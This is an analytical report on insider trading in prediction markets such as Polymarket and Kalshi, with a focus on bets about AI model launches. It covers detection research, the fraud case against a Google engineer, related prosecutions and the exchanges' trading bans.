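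The same problem affects the browser wallets. Saincome's figure covers only wallets that bet on the right outcome, so it can't be treated like 13 people all guessing right by coin toss, which has a 1 in 8,192 chance. Judging the figure would require knowing how many new wallets bet the other way in those 40 hours, and how many usually appear in 40 hours when no launch follows. The bets also may not have been independent, since a single convincing rumour could have brought in all 13.

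Rumours about AI models are common, and some are accurate. Struct, a website that displays Polymarket contracts, lists one on whether Anthropic would release a model called Claude Mythos by the end of April 2026. Its rules refer to "the leak" that had already revealed the model, so every trader who read the contract knew the model existed. A promotional article by PredictStreet (2026) describes heavy betting, with the price at 56%, on a release of Claude 5 by the end of March, after names of unreleased models reportedly appeared in the logs of Google's cloud service. A programmer who spots such a name and opens an account to bet on it will look like an employee to Unusual Whales. So will a journalist or business partner who has inside information because the company told them about the launch in confidence.

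The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, studied Polymarket's military contracts in *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. It found that large accounts and automated traders copied positions that suspected insiders had taken around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. If the same happens before AI launches, one employee's bet could prompt a cluster of suspicious-looking bets by other traders.

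So a flag is a reason to investigate. It could be very useful to the company, which can compare the time of the bet with its own records, but it leaves several explanations open for everyone else.

### Searching the whole ledger

In 2026, several researchers tried to measure informed trading across all of Polymarket. The largest of these studies, by Roberto Gómez-Cram of London Business School and colleagues, covers 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes that study's methods in detail.

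Gómez-Cram and colleagues first tried to separate skill from luck. For each account, they randomly reversed the direction of trades, so that a purchase became a sale, but kept each trade's event, size, price and time the same. All trades on one event were reversed together. They repeated this 10,000 times per account and checked how often the random version made as much money as the real one. If this happened less than 5% of the time, they classed the account as a skilled winner.

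Suppose an account made ten equal bets at 50 cents, each on a separate launch, and won nine. Of the 1,024 ways to choose sides in ten bets, only 11 win nine or more. Choosing sides at random would therefore do as well about 1% of the time, so the account passes the test for skill. An account that won a single bet, like the wallet that bet on Altman's return, can't pass however much money it made, because a coin toss would have picked the same side half the time. The researchers therefore restricted the test to accounts that had traded on at least ten events.

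They found 54,477 skilled winners, 3.14% of all accounts. That number isn't very informative by itself, because about one in twenty accounts with no skill would also pass a 5% test. Splitting the events at random into two sets gives better evidence. Of the accounts that looked skilled on the first set, 44% still looked skilled on the second, compared with about 10% for mutual fund managers in earlier research. Some Polymarket traders clearly know more than others, but the test can't show whether that comes from studying basketball carefully or from having a friend at OpenAI.

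To find people who had used a single secret, Gómez-Cram and colleagues instead searched for recently opened accounts that concentrated on one event, traded and earned more than a minimum amount, and went quiet once the event was over. They found 1,950, roughly one in 900 accounts. The criteria are close to those of Unusual Whales and have the same weakness. Nechepurenko points out that nobody has tested them against a list of known insiders, so the share of false alarms is unknown. One account the researchers flagged for bets on the capture of Venezuela's president had made exactly the profit that US prosecutors attribute to the soldier Gannon Van Dyke. This match is encouraging, but it is little evidence about the other accounts. The 1,950 also come from the whole of Polymarket, where AI is a small subject.

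Mitts and Ofir scored each combination of a wallet and a market, because an insider may know about one event and nothing about the next. Their score combines five signals: the bet's size relative to other people's bets, its size relative to the trader's other bets, the profit, how soon before the event the trader bet, and how one-sided the bets were. They examined Polymarket from February 2024 to February 2026 and found 210,718 suspicious combinations. The traders won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in unusual profits, an average of about $680 per combination.

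A 69.9% win rate isn't remarkable in itself, since anyone who buys at 70 cents should win about 70% of the time. The method also selects for winners, because profit is one of its five signals. But Mitts and Ofir found that the win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above a random baseline, which makes luck an unlikely explanation for the group as a whole. Good research, leaks and copying all remain possible explanations.

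Mitts and Ofir say the $143 million is almost certainly a lower bound, because they left out sales, positions under $500 and traders who deliberately kept their bets small. But the figure measures unusual profits, which may not all have come from insiders. In a Columbia Law School interview, *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts says that the method is only a statistical screen and that he and Ofir don't know, in any given case, whether a trader got the information improperly. He even counts forecasts from traders' own county-by-county election models as non-public information, since nobody else had them.

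### How much the price moved before the news

For someone who uses these markets as forecasts, it matters less who traded than whether the price moved in time. Nechepurenko's information leakage score measures this directly. It is the share of the price's total move that took place before the news came out:

(price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final value − opening price).

Suppose a contract on a launch opens at 20 cents, trades at 60 cents just before the announcement and then pays a dollar. The score is (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.5, so half of the move came before the announcement. A score of 0 means the price just before the announcement was the same as the opening price, and a negative score means it had moved away from the final payout. A high score doesn't prove anyone cheated, because good forecasting from public information also moves the price early.

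Nechepurenko cites trading before the launches of OpenAI's browser and Google's Gemini 3.0 as documented cases of insider trading. But the inventory of eight episodes that accompanies the score includes neither case, so it doesn't show how far prices moved before an OpenAI launch. Its only corporate episode concerns Google's 2025 search rankings. The others concern elections, military operations, the US approval of Bitcoin funds and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

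The score has also proved hard to use. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) started with 12,708 contracts on military, corporate and regulatory events and produced scores for only 88 of them. The eight episodes in the inventory comprise 32 contracts, of which only the one on Bitcoin funds could be scored. Its score was 0.012, which means that only about 1% of the price's move came before the event.

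Many contracts dropped out because their wording was too vague to fix a time for the event. Among the 88 that remained, only 12 scores stayed reasonably stable when Nechepurenko shifted the assumed time. For one contract on the US-Iran conflict, the score was 0.113 when the time came from news articles and −0.331 when it was based on when the contract settled.

The typical score was below zero in every group of contracts, but traders weren't necessarily badly informed. A contract on a launch by 31 December should get cheaper every day that passes without a launch, so if the launch comes on 30 December, the price will be near its lowest point just beforehand. When Nechepurenko corrected for this decline, the typical score rose to about zero for formal regulatory decisions but stayed clearly negative for regulatory announcements. Neither result suggests that insiders usually push the price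 most of the way before the public finds out.

### Deadlines and the value of a date

Nechepurenko also reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases, or seven of the eight in the inventory, involve deadline contracts, which are bets on whether something will happen by a certain date. The eight cases are ones that journalists and researchers had already noticed, not a random sample. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 47% to almost 100%. One would also have to know how many comparable contracts have deadlines, because if nearly all of them do, insiders have little else to bet on.

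There is still good reason to expect insiders to bet on deadline contracts. In December 2025, anyone who followed AI could guess that OpenAI would release another model soon, but an outsider didn't know whether it would come by the 13th.

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) shows how to separate these two kinds of knowledge. Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines, and together the prices show when traders expect the event. Suppose a contract on a launch by 15 December costs 30 cents, and one on a launch by 31 March costs 90 cents. Traders then see a 90% chance of a launch by the end of March and, if it happens by then, a one-in-three chance that it will come by 15 December (0.30 ÷ 0.90).

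The profit on q shares of the earlier contract splits into

qG(Y − π) + qY(y − G).

Here π is the price of the contract with the later deadline (0.90), and G is the earlier contract's price divided by π (one third). Y is 1 if the launch happens by the later deadline and 0 otherwise, and y is the same for the earlier deadline. The first term is the profit from knowing whether the launch will happen, and the second is the profit from knowing when.

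An employee who knows that the launch is set for 11 December buys 1,000 of the earlier shares for $300 and makes $700. The first term accounts for $33 of the profit and the second for $667. Almost all of the profit comes from knowing the date, which a company keeps on its internal calendar.

Fan and colleagues applied the method to 338 sets of contracts on geopolitical conflicts. Only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. One day before the first public report, prices were on the right side of 50% for only 56% of 208 unscheduled events. In a comparison group of 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates were known in advance, prices were on the right side for all of them. An AI launch falls between the two, because the company has a schedule that the public doesn't know. If launches resemble conflicts in this respect, a high price on a launch contract means that the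 launch is likely, but not that it is days away.

### Did the bets make the forecasts better?

Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, has defended informed traders as a source of information. In 2025, according to Gizmodo, he praised the financial incentive that the site gives people to reveal what they know. A finding by Gómez-Cram partly supports him. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram reports that prediction markets correctly forecast 78% of companies' earnings results a day in advance, compared with 62% for analysts. The comparison doesn't show how much of that advantage comes from employees and how much from outsiders who study the companies better.

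Employees who trade on a launch date can improve a forecast. If their purchases raise the price from 30% to 60% and the launch then happens, the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.16. But if the price rises only in the last 40 hours of a 30-day contract, the average squared error over the month falls only to 0.47.

An insider makes less on each further share as the price rises, and so has good reason to buy quietly and late. The price may then move very little, as it did before the US and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026. Mitts and Ofir report that six new wallets made about $1.2 million on shares that paid out if a strike came by that date, some bought for as little as 10 cents. One account placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price still implied a 17% chance. A week earlier, according to Fan and colleagues, the contract had traded at 20 cents. Someone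 who checked the price an hour before the news would have seen no sign of what the wallets' owners seem to have known.

For OpenAI's launches, the known bets also came late, between a few hours and about a week before the event. In principle, an outsider could have spotted them in the ledger, since the age of a wallet and the size of its stake are visible immediately. But whether a bet was right is known only afterwards, so Mitts and Ofir's method, which uses profit as one of its signals, can't run in advance. An outsider who saw bets on a browser launch from 13 new wallets in October 2025 would have had to decide whether the bettors knew something or had all read the same rumour.

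Following suspicious traders doesn't seem to help much either. Fan and colleagues found that a small group of large accounts earned most of the profits from timing, but once they took the current price into account, no group's trades helped to predict whether an event would happen within days. In ACDC's study of military contracts, the suspected insiders earned an average return of 132%, while the large accounts that tended to follow them lost 2% and the automated traders lost 1%. Any gains from copying were too small to make either group profitable overall, perhaps because the cheap shares are gone by the time a bet is visible.

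It is also unclear who would benefit from 40 hours' notice of a browser launch. A rival about to launch its own product might change its plans, and a journalist might get a story. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing would gain almost nothing, because OpenAI will announce the launch two days later. An employee's honest view of what models will be able to do in two years would be far more useful to that government, but betting on that would tie up the employee's money for two years, and the employee might be wrong.

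Apart from fees, the $13,000 that four accounts made on GPT-5.2 came from other traders. Some of those traders were determined to bet against the launch and would have lost the same amount to an optimist with no inside information. But an insider who wants several thousand shares also draws in people who wouldn't otherwise have found anyone to bet against.

Mitts and Ofir describe their $143 million figure for all of Polymarket as a transfer from ordinary traders to better-informed ones. That is about 1% of the trading volume in Gómez-Cram and colleagues' study, which covers a slightly different period. More than two thirds of accounts in that study lost money, but most of the money they lost didn't go to insiders or experts, since accounts that the researchers classed as merely lucky took 69% of the gains.

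The greater danger to the forecasts may be that ordinary traders leave. Mitts warns in the Columbia Law School interview that the average customer won't want to use a platform with a reputation for insiders. People who bet on OpenAI's launches from public information set the price for most of a contract's life. If they stop because someone at the company always seems to be on the other side of the trade, the price will be of little use as a forecast until the last day or two, when employees start trading.

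## The prosecution of a Google engineer over bets on company data

On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with fraud over bets on Polymarket. They say he used the company's confidential data to win about $1.2 million. The bets in the charges were on Google's Year in Search, an annual ranking of top searches, and none concerned an AI milestone. But prosecutors would probably use the same legal theory against a lab employee who bet on a secret launch date. It is still unclear whether the theory covers contracts like these.

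### The allegations

The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York states in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (2026) that all the facts in the criminal complaint are only allegations, and no trial has tested them.

Edelstein (2026), in *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case*, recounts the events described in the complaint. On 15 October 2025, Spagnuolo looked up the Year in Search data in an internal tool with a banner that included the words "Google Confidential" in red. The next day, a Polymarket account named AlphaRaccoon placed its first bets on the results. By the time Google published the results on 4 December, the account had staked about $2.75 million on roughly 25 contracts, and almost every bet won.

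*Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (Lee, 2026) quotes the complaint's figures for four of the bets. The last column below shows roughly what each would have earned, before fees, if the account held its shares to the end.

| Bet | Stake | Average price of a share | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori is not the most-searched person | $937,688 | 85 cents | $165,000 |
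| Pope Leo XIV is not the most-searched person | $613,587 | 56 cents | $482,000 |
| Donald Trump is not the most-searched person | $509,149 | 90 cents | $57,000 |
| Donald Trump is not in the top five | $171,612 | 66 cents | $88,000 |

The complaint describes the 25 or so outcomes as unlikely in the market's view, which doesn't fit these four. Shares in all four cost more than 50 cents, so traders already thought "no" was more likely. (The prices can't be for "yes" shares, because the Censori bet alone would then have made over $5 million.) These four bets used about 80% of the money and would account for about two thirds of the profit.

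In October, Kendrick Lamar topped Google's internal list, and AlphaRaccoon bet on him. Spagnuolo allegedly checked again on 27 November, saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken Lamar, and bet on d4vd at odds barely above zero. ABC7's *Google employee charged with fraud after D4vd search bet won $1M* quotes the complaint as saying that he knew the outcome of his wagers before the trading public did. That seems too strong for the October bet on Lamar, since the list later changed. An AI company's planned launch date is similar inside information, because it is valuable to a bettor but can still change.

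As with the strike on Iran, the market price gave the public little warning. A week before the announcement, it still implied that the person who came first had almost no chance.

### Tracing the account

Discord and X users began to speculate that AlphaRaccoon was a Google insider. The account's name then reverted to a string of characters, but the bets were still on the public ledger.

According to Edelstein's summary of the complaint, about $5 million in cryptocurrency moved from the Polymarket account to another wallet after the contracts settled, and then through a series of exchanges and a service that advertises privacy. An earlier payment linked that wallet to Spagnuolo. In November, about $149,980 had gone from it, through a swapping service, to an account with a payment company, opened in his name with his Italian identity card. Spagnuolo's LinkedIn profile describes him as the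 creator of an early open-source tool for analysing Bitcoin transactions.

This evidence is much stronger than anything outsiders had on the OpenAI wallets. Investigators could match the times of the bets to when Spagnuolo looked at the data, and connect the wallet to an identity document.

Press reports have also linked AlphaRaccoon to bets on releases of Google's Gemini models, which would be AI milestones. Prosecutors did not mention such bets in their announcement, and the figures of $2.75 million and $1.2 million both refer to Year in Search. The $5 million that left the account is about $1 million more than those stakes and winnings combined. The difference could have come from other bets, but it could equally be money the owner deposited and never bet.

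### Whom the trader deceived

In US commodity markets, it isn't illegal just to know more than the person on the other side of a trade. A farmer can sell wheat futures because their own crop looks good. The government alleges that Spagnuolo cheated Google by secretly using its data for his own profit. Google had given him access to the data for his work, and he had certified that he understood its confidentiality policies. Lawyers call this kind of cheating misappropriation. The employer is the victim, so prosecutors don't need to show that Spagnuolo owed any duty to the traders who lost.

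It follows that an employee who bets with the employer's informed permission hasn't misappropriated anything, however unfair the bet is to other traders.

Prosecutors must then connect the deception to a federal crime, and they have charged two kinds of fraud. One is commodities fraud under the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures and similar contracts. Section 6(c)(1) of the act and the CFTC's Rule 180.1 ban deceptive schemes involving several kinds of contract, including swaps. The CFTC says the Polymarket contracts were swaps, and it has also sued Spagnuolo for restitution, penalties and a trading ban.

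The other is wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Wire fraud doesn't require the contracts to be swaps, but it does require the confidential information to count as property. *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited*, by the law firm Sidley, explains why that is difficult to establish. A manager at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, had bought items he knew the company was about to feature on its homepage. In July 2025, the federal appeals court for New York threw out his conviction. It held that confidential business information is property only if it has economic value of its own to the company, and that the choice of featured items wasn't central enough to OpenSea's business.

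The complaint against Spagnuolo therefore describes at length what Year in Search is worth to Google. It alleges that the company invests heavily in the campaign, that the coordinated announcement brings in users and advertising revenue, and that early disclosure would reduce both. One weakness in this argument is that Spagnuolo isn't accused of publishing the results. His bets could have revealed them, but that would harm Google less directly than a leak.

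The maximum sentence is 10 years for commodities fraud and 20 for wire fraud. Spagnuolo also faces a money laundering charge, which carries a maximum of 20 years and depends on the money having come from a crime.

Securities law, the usual basis for insider-trading cases, covers shares, bonds and contracts closely tied to them. A contract on who tops a search ranking gives its owner no claim on Google and doesn't follow its share price. An event contract about a single company can count as securities-based, but only if the event directly affects that company's finances or financial statements. It would be hard to argue that Google's finances depend on whether Lamar or d4vd ranks first.

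### Whether the bets were swaps

Spagnuolo's lawyers told the judge that they were considering several defences, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*. In September 2026, they asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he was gambling. The court does not appear to have ruled on that request yet.

The argument matters because the Commodity Exchange Act doesn't cover ordinary gambling, which is mostly a matter for the states. In finance, a swap is usually an agreement to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. The act defines swaps much more broadly, to include contracts whose payout depends on an event with potential financial, economic or commercial consequences. Almost any event has some consequence of this kind, so courts have to decide where the definition stops.

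The same dispute has gone further in the case of the soldier Gannon Van Dyke. In April 2026, a month before the charges against Spagnuolo, prosecutors accused Van Dyke of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Sidley's *The First Prediction Market Insider Trading Case* describes it as apparently the first case of its kind. DeFi Rate's *CFTC’s First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged* covers the CFTC's parallel lawsuit, in which the agency argues that the contract was a swap because Maduro's removal could affect oil prices, Venezuelan government bonds and the country's currency. Van Dyke's lawyers say this stretches the law too far, because the contract wasn't tied to any financial product or benchmark.

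In the criminal case, prosecutors call the Maduro contracts "inherently economic" and say they would be swaps even under the test used by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in another part of the country (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*).

The Google contracts are a harder case for the government. As Sidley notes, Year in Search seems to affect mainly Google's own revenue, not wider markets. Even the link to Google's revenue is weak. The government says in its complaint that Google profits from the campaign and from keeping the results secret until the announcement, but Google would presumably earn about the same whichever singer came first. Evidence that the data is valuable property therefore does little to show that the event people bet on had economic consequences.

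#### The Novig ruling

In November 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to block New York's gambling laws in a case about Novig, a company that offers contracts on sports. The judge held that these contracts aren't swaps (iGaming Times, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*, 2026).

The ruling helps Spagnuolo only to a degree. It comes from the same court as his case, but federal trial judges don't have to follow one another. A month earlier, a judge in Chicago had found that Kalshi's contracts on sports championships probably are swaps, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Federal Judge Blocks Illinois Licensing of Kalshi's Sports Contracts*. VitalLaw's *CFTC* reports two rulemakings in which the agency also treats sports event contracts, but not bets with a sportsbook, as swaps. Courts don't have to accept an agency's reading of a law, though.

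The ruling's reasoning could matter more to Spagnuolo than its outcome. An objection that applies only to sports, which states have long regulated as gambling, wouldn't affect a contract on search rankings. But if a contract fails because the result it covers has too little economic effect, a contract on Year in Search looks at least as vulnerable as one on a championship, which brings in hotel and merchandise sales.

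A decision by the Second Circuit, the appeals court above Manhattan's federal judges, would carry much more weight. Kalshi has asked that court to protect it temporarily from action by New York. Law360's *2nd Circ. Judge Denies Kalshi Shield From NY Action, For Now* reports that a single judge passed the request to a panel of three. The panel could rule on that request without deciding what counts as a swap.

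Even a complete victory for Spagnuolo on this point would leave the wire-fraud charge, which doesn't depend on the definition.

The first answer may come from Van Dyke's trial. Prosecutors opposed his request for dismissal in August, as described in ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026), and the judge allowed the CFTC to oppose it too. Tupikova (2026) reported on 7 December in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* that he was due to stand trial, with the question of swaps left for the trial. A lawyer quoted by the law firm McKool Smith expected the definition of a swap to matter most when the judge instructs the jury. Even if Van Dyke is convicted, Spagnuolo could still argue that a celebrity ranking is nothing like the fall of a government.

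### A trader in Switzerland

Spagnuolo has another possible defence that most staff at American AI companies wouldn't have. He lives in Switzerland and allegedly traded on Polymarket's international platform, which doesn't allow US customers. The Commodity Exchange Act applies to swap activity abroad only if it has a direct and significant connection with, or effect on, US commerce.

Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin (2026), in *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, compare the engineer's case with that of Phillips, a British hedge-fund manager. Phillips held an option that would pay out if the exchange rate between the dollar and the South African rand fell to a certain level, and he sold hundreds of millions of dollars to push it there. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction in September 2025, partly because a US bank, Morgan Stanley, had to pay the resulting $20 million.

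The government hasn't alleged that anyone on the other side of Spagnuolo's trades was in the US. It points out that the Polymarket team that chooses which contracts to list works mainly in New York, and that some of the computers processing the trades are in the US. The trial court in Phillips's case had already found that the location of computers wasn't enough. Goldstein and colleagues think the government's best argument is the harm to Google, an American company, but no court has tested that argument.

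An OpenAI engineer who bet from San Francisco would be much easier to prosecute than Spagnuolo. An employee of a Chinese lab who bet from Beijing on that lab's next model would be harder to prosecute, because the employer, as well as the bettor, would be outside the United States. This gap in enforcement is considerable because prediction markets list contracts on AI models from all over the world.

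### The reported case at KPMG

US authorities have reportedly also been preparing charges against an employee of the accounting firm KPMG over bets on the firm's audit clients. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in InternetUA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному гравцю $22 тис* (2026), found 19 linked Polymarket accounts that had bet on whether 18 companies audited by KPMG would beat forecasts of their quarterly results. The accounts won on 41 of 42 contracts but made only about $22,000.

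Luck is an unlikely explanation. Suppose each bet had a 78% chance of winning, which is how often prediction markets forecast earnings correctly a day ahead, according to research by Gómez-Cram. At least 41 wins in 42 independent bets would then happen about once in 2,650 tries. Someone who searches through enough accounts will find a few records like that produced by luck, so the accounts' other bets are better evidence. The accounts did much worse on companies with different auditors, whereas a trader who was good at reading financial statements should have done about as well on both groups.

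An economic consequence is easier to show here than in Spagnuolo's case because a company's earnings move its share price. For the same reason, contracts on earnings come closer to securities law. The sum is also small, so if the charges go ahead, they will suggest that prosecutors are willing to pursue winnings not much larger than the $13,000 that four accounts made on GPT-5.2.

### What this would mean for a lab employee

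In the earlier example, an employee learns that a launch planned for the end of March has slipped and buys "no" shares. If company policy forbids using confidential information for personal gain, as OpenAI's does, the bet fits the misappropriation theory well. The launch date of a major model also seems more likely to count as property than OpenSea's choices of what to feature on its homepage, because models are an AI company's main business and rivals could use the date to time their own launches.

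The contract is also more plausibly a swap than the ones on Year in Search, because a major launch can itself affect the share prices of rivals and suppliers. The defence could reply that the contract is about the launch date, and that whether a model comes out on 30 March or 2 April may not matter much to anyone's business, even if the model itself matters a great deal.

The theory doesn't reach an employee who bets only on public knowledge, even one with the power to delay the launch. An employee who delays a launch to win a bet would be more like Phillips, who changed the event that his option depended on. The ban on deceptive schemes also covers manipulation, so prosecutors would have a basis for a case, but they would have to prove why the employee acted. It is hard to find an innocent reason for selling hundreds of millions of dollars to trigger an option, but a tester who reports a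 borderline fault on 29 March could easily have one. Van Dyke's case won't clarify this much. He helped plan the raid, according to *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026), and took part in it, but the accusation concerns what he knew, not an attempt to change the outcome.

An employee who uses the same secret to post a forecast for points is in a very different legal position. No contract pays out, so there is no swap and the Commodity Exchange Act does not apply. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and points on a website are unlikely to qualify. A cash prize would make the wire fraud question less clear, because an employee who won it using a confidential date would have made money from the employer's information. With or without a prize, the employer could dismiss the employee for revealing a secret.

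The theory also doesn't cover a false forecast by someone with a stake in what others believe. An executive who holds shares and publicly predicts AGI by 2027, while privately expecting it much later, hasn't taken information from the company or bought an event contract. Securities law might apply if investors relied on the prediction, but prosecutors would have to prove what the executive really believed.

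## What Kalshi and Polymarket forbid and how they enforce it

An exchange can ban trades that federal law allows, because customers must accept its rules to open an account. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) note in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that some platforms' insider trading bans cover trades the authorities may be unable to pursue, since federal commodities law generally requires a breach of duty. Kalshi bans bets on secret information even by people who owe nobody a duty. Both Kalshi and Polymarket also ban bets by people who can influence the outcome.

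### Who may not trade

Kalshi's bans are in clauses 5.17(y) and 5.17(z) of its rulebook, according to its *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026). Clause (y) covers anyone who has material non-public information about the event, and anyone who works for or is affiliated with the "source agency", the organisation whose statements or data settle the contract. Clause (z) covers anyone with influence on the outcome. The numbering changes between editions. An older Kalshi list, which already named OpenAI as the source agency for contracts on GPT-5, cites Rule 5.13(s).

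Polymarket runs two venues. Polymarket US is a CFTC-supervised exchange. The international site runs on a blockchain, excludes US traders and handles most of the company's trading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026). On 23 March 2026, just over three months after the bets on GPT-5.2, Polymarket announced more explicit bans for both venues. The US exchange's bans are in clauses 7.2(g), (h) and (i), dated 20 March, as cited in Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026). The international site's bans are in its terms of use.

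| | Kalshi | Polymarket US | Polymarket international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | Bans anyone who has it or is in a position to get it | Bans anyone whose use of it would breach a duty | Same as Polymarket US |
| Tips | No separate ban, but a tip can be non-public information | Bans anyone who knows, or should know, that the tipper couldn't trade | Same as Polymarket US |
| Influence | Bans anyone with any influence, direct or indirect | Bans anyone whose position lets them affect the outcome, or who trades at such a person's direction | Same as Polymarket US |
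| Staff of the source | Bans all of them | No separate ban | No separate ban |
| Identity | Verified | Customer checks | Email address or wallet |
| Fines | Yes | Yes | None listed |

The biggest difference between the two exchanges' rules is whether a trade must involve a breach of duty to be banned. Polymarket US's *Market Integrity* gives the example of a person in a park who overhears rehearsals near a stadium, learns how long the national anthem will last, and may bet on it. By the same logic, a stranger who overhears two engineers on a train discussing a launch date may bet on the launch. An engineer's flatmate may not bet if the engineer breached a duty by sharing the date and the flatmate has reason to know that. Kalshi's ban, read literally, covers the stranger too.

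Kalshi's *Prohibited trading* also applies the ban to people who are "in a position to access" secret information. The Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo would therefore have broken Kalshi's rules even if he had bet on Year in Search before opening the internal tool. Polymarket's information ban would have applied only once he had the data.

Kalshi's wording on influence is too broad to apply easily. If Google launches a model early, OpenAI may hurry its own launch, so a Google engineer has some indirect influence over OpenAI's date. Kalshi seems unlikely to discipline that engineer. Polymarket's wording clearly covers a reviewer who can hold up a launch, but perhaps not a programmer whose bug might delay it.

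### How the bans apply to AI contracts

Which employees are banned depends on who supplies the result. In Kalshi's contracts on whether a company will release a model by a given date, the company is the source agency, so none of its employees may trade, whatever their job. For people who work elsewhere, such as staff at a cloud provider that will host the model or journalists who have seen it under embargo, the ban depends on what they know or can influence.

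Kalshi keeps some power to overrule the company. In a 2022 filing with the CFTC, Kalshi reserved the right to replace a source agency if something affects the agency's reliability or transparency. It can also review an outcome before paying out. If a company announced a release that nobody could use, Kalshi wouldn't have to accept the announcement.

Kalshi's terms for these contracts set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per trader for each version of the contract. In futures markets, such a level usually lets the exchange question a trader about a position but isn't a hard cap. The 13 wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser on Polymarket staked just under $24,000 each on average, so the average stake would have been below Kalshi's level.

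#### The top-ranked model

Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract pays if a named model is first on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at 10 a.m. on a set date. Visitors to the Arena compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. LMSYS, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, is the contract's source agency.

The employer ban therefore applies to staff at LMSYS, not at the companies whose models compete. An OpenAI accountant who has no access to news about models may bet on the leaderboard, but not on an OpenAI release. A researcher who has seen an unreleased model's results may not bet on either. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?*, a listing for a related Kalshi contract, includes the bans on source-agency staff and on holders of non-public information, but not the ban on influence. A lab employee who read only the listing might think influence was allowed,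 although clause 5.17(z) bans it for every contract.

A lab can tune a model to please the Arena's voters, and a small difference in score can decide the contract. The contract uses "Rank (UB)", which is one plus the number of models that are statistically better. If one model scores 1,500 and another 1,496, each with a margin of error of 6 points, their ranges overlap. Both rank first if no other model is statistically better, and the tie-break gives the contract to the model with 1,500. If the scores are also equal, the model with more votes wins, and if the votes are equal too, the model released earlier wins.

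A Kalshi contract on companies instead of models pays if the named company has the top-ranked model on any day in the period. A researcher who knows that a much stronger model will come out a week before the deadline is nearly certain to win a bet on its developer, even if a rival retakes the lead two days later.

#### An announcement of AGI

Contracts on an AGI announcement are similar to one of the bets that Polymarket's *Our Commitment* forbids, a chief executive's bet on whether they will use a particular word on an earnings call. Polymarket's AGI contract pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that the company has created AGI. According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, official information from OpenAI is the primary source, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. By June 2026, 504 traders had traded about $78,000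 on the contract, so an insider probably could not have made a large profit.

On Polymarket, OpenAI's chief executive may not trade this contract, and neither may an employee whom the chief executive encourages to buy. But an OpenAI employee with no confidential information and no say in announcements may trade it, because Polymarket does not ban source-agency staff. Kalshi does, and its version of the contract also uses OpenAI as the source, so no OpenAI employee may trade it there.

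The two exchanges also differ in who interprets an ambiguous statement. If an OpenAI executive said in an interview that the company had "basically" built AGI, Kalshi would decide whether that was an announcement. Polymarket uses UMA, a blockchain system in which someone proposes an outcome and stakes money on it. If others dispute the proposal, the decision can go to a vote of people who hold UMA's cryptocurrency. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* notes that only approved accounts may propose an outcome for this contract, and that the contract lists several sources without saying which one prevails if they disagree.

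These votes can introduce another conflict of interest, because a voter may also own shares in the contract. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes disputes that anonymous crypto traders settled after arguing in an online chatroom. As worded, Polymarket's ban on influence covers the event but not a vote about what the event meant, though its general ban on manipulation might apply to the vote.

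#### A pause in development

A contract can also be much easier to trigger than its title suggests. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. On a literal reading, a manager could meet this condition by stopping one small experiment for a safety check. But the evidence has to come from the companies or *The New York Times*, so whoever decides what they publish has more influence over the contract than the manager does. *The New York Times* is also a source agency, so its reporters may not trade either.

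On 10 October 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of that month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

### How Kalshi enforces its rules

Under a system announced on 9 June 2026, Kalshi scores each proposed contract for risk before trading begins. A contract scores higher if it concerns corporate events such as product releases, or if a single person or an opaque group decides the outcome. A contract on a model release meets both criteria. Kalshi says it may reject less important contracts with high scores. This leaves the popular high-scoring contracts, on which an insider can win the most.

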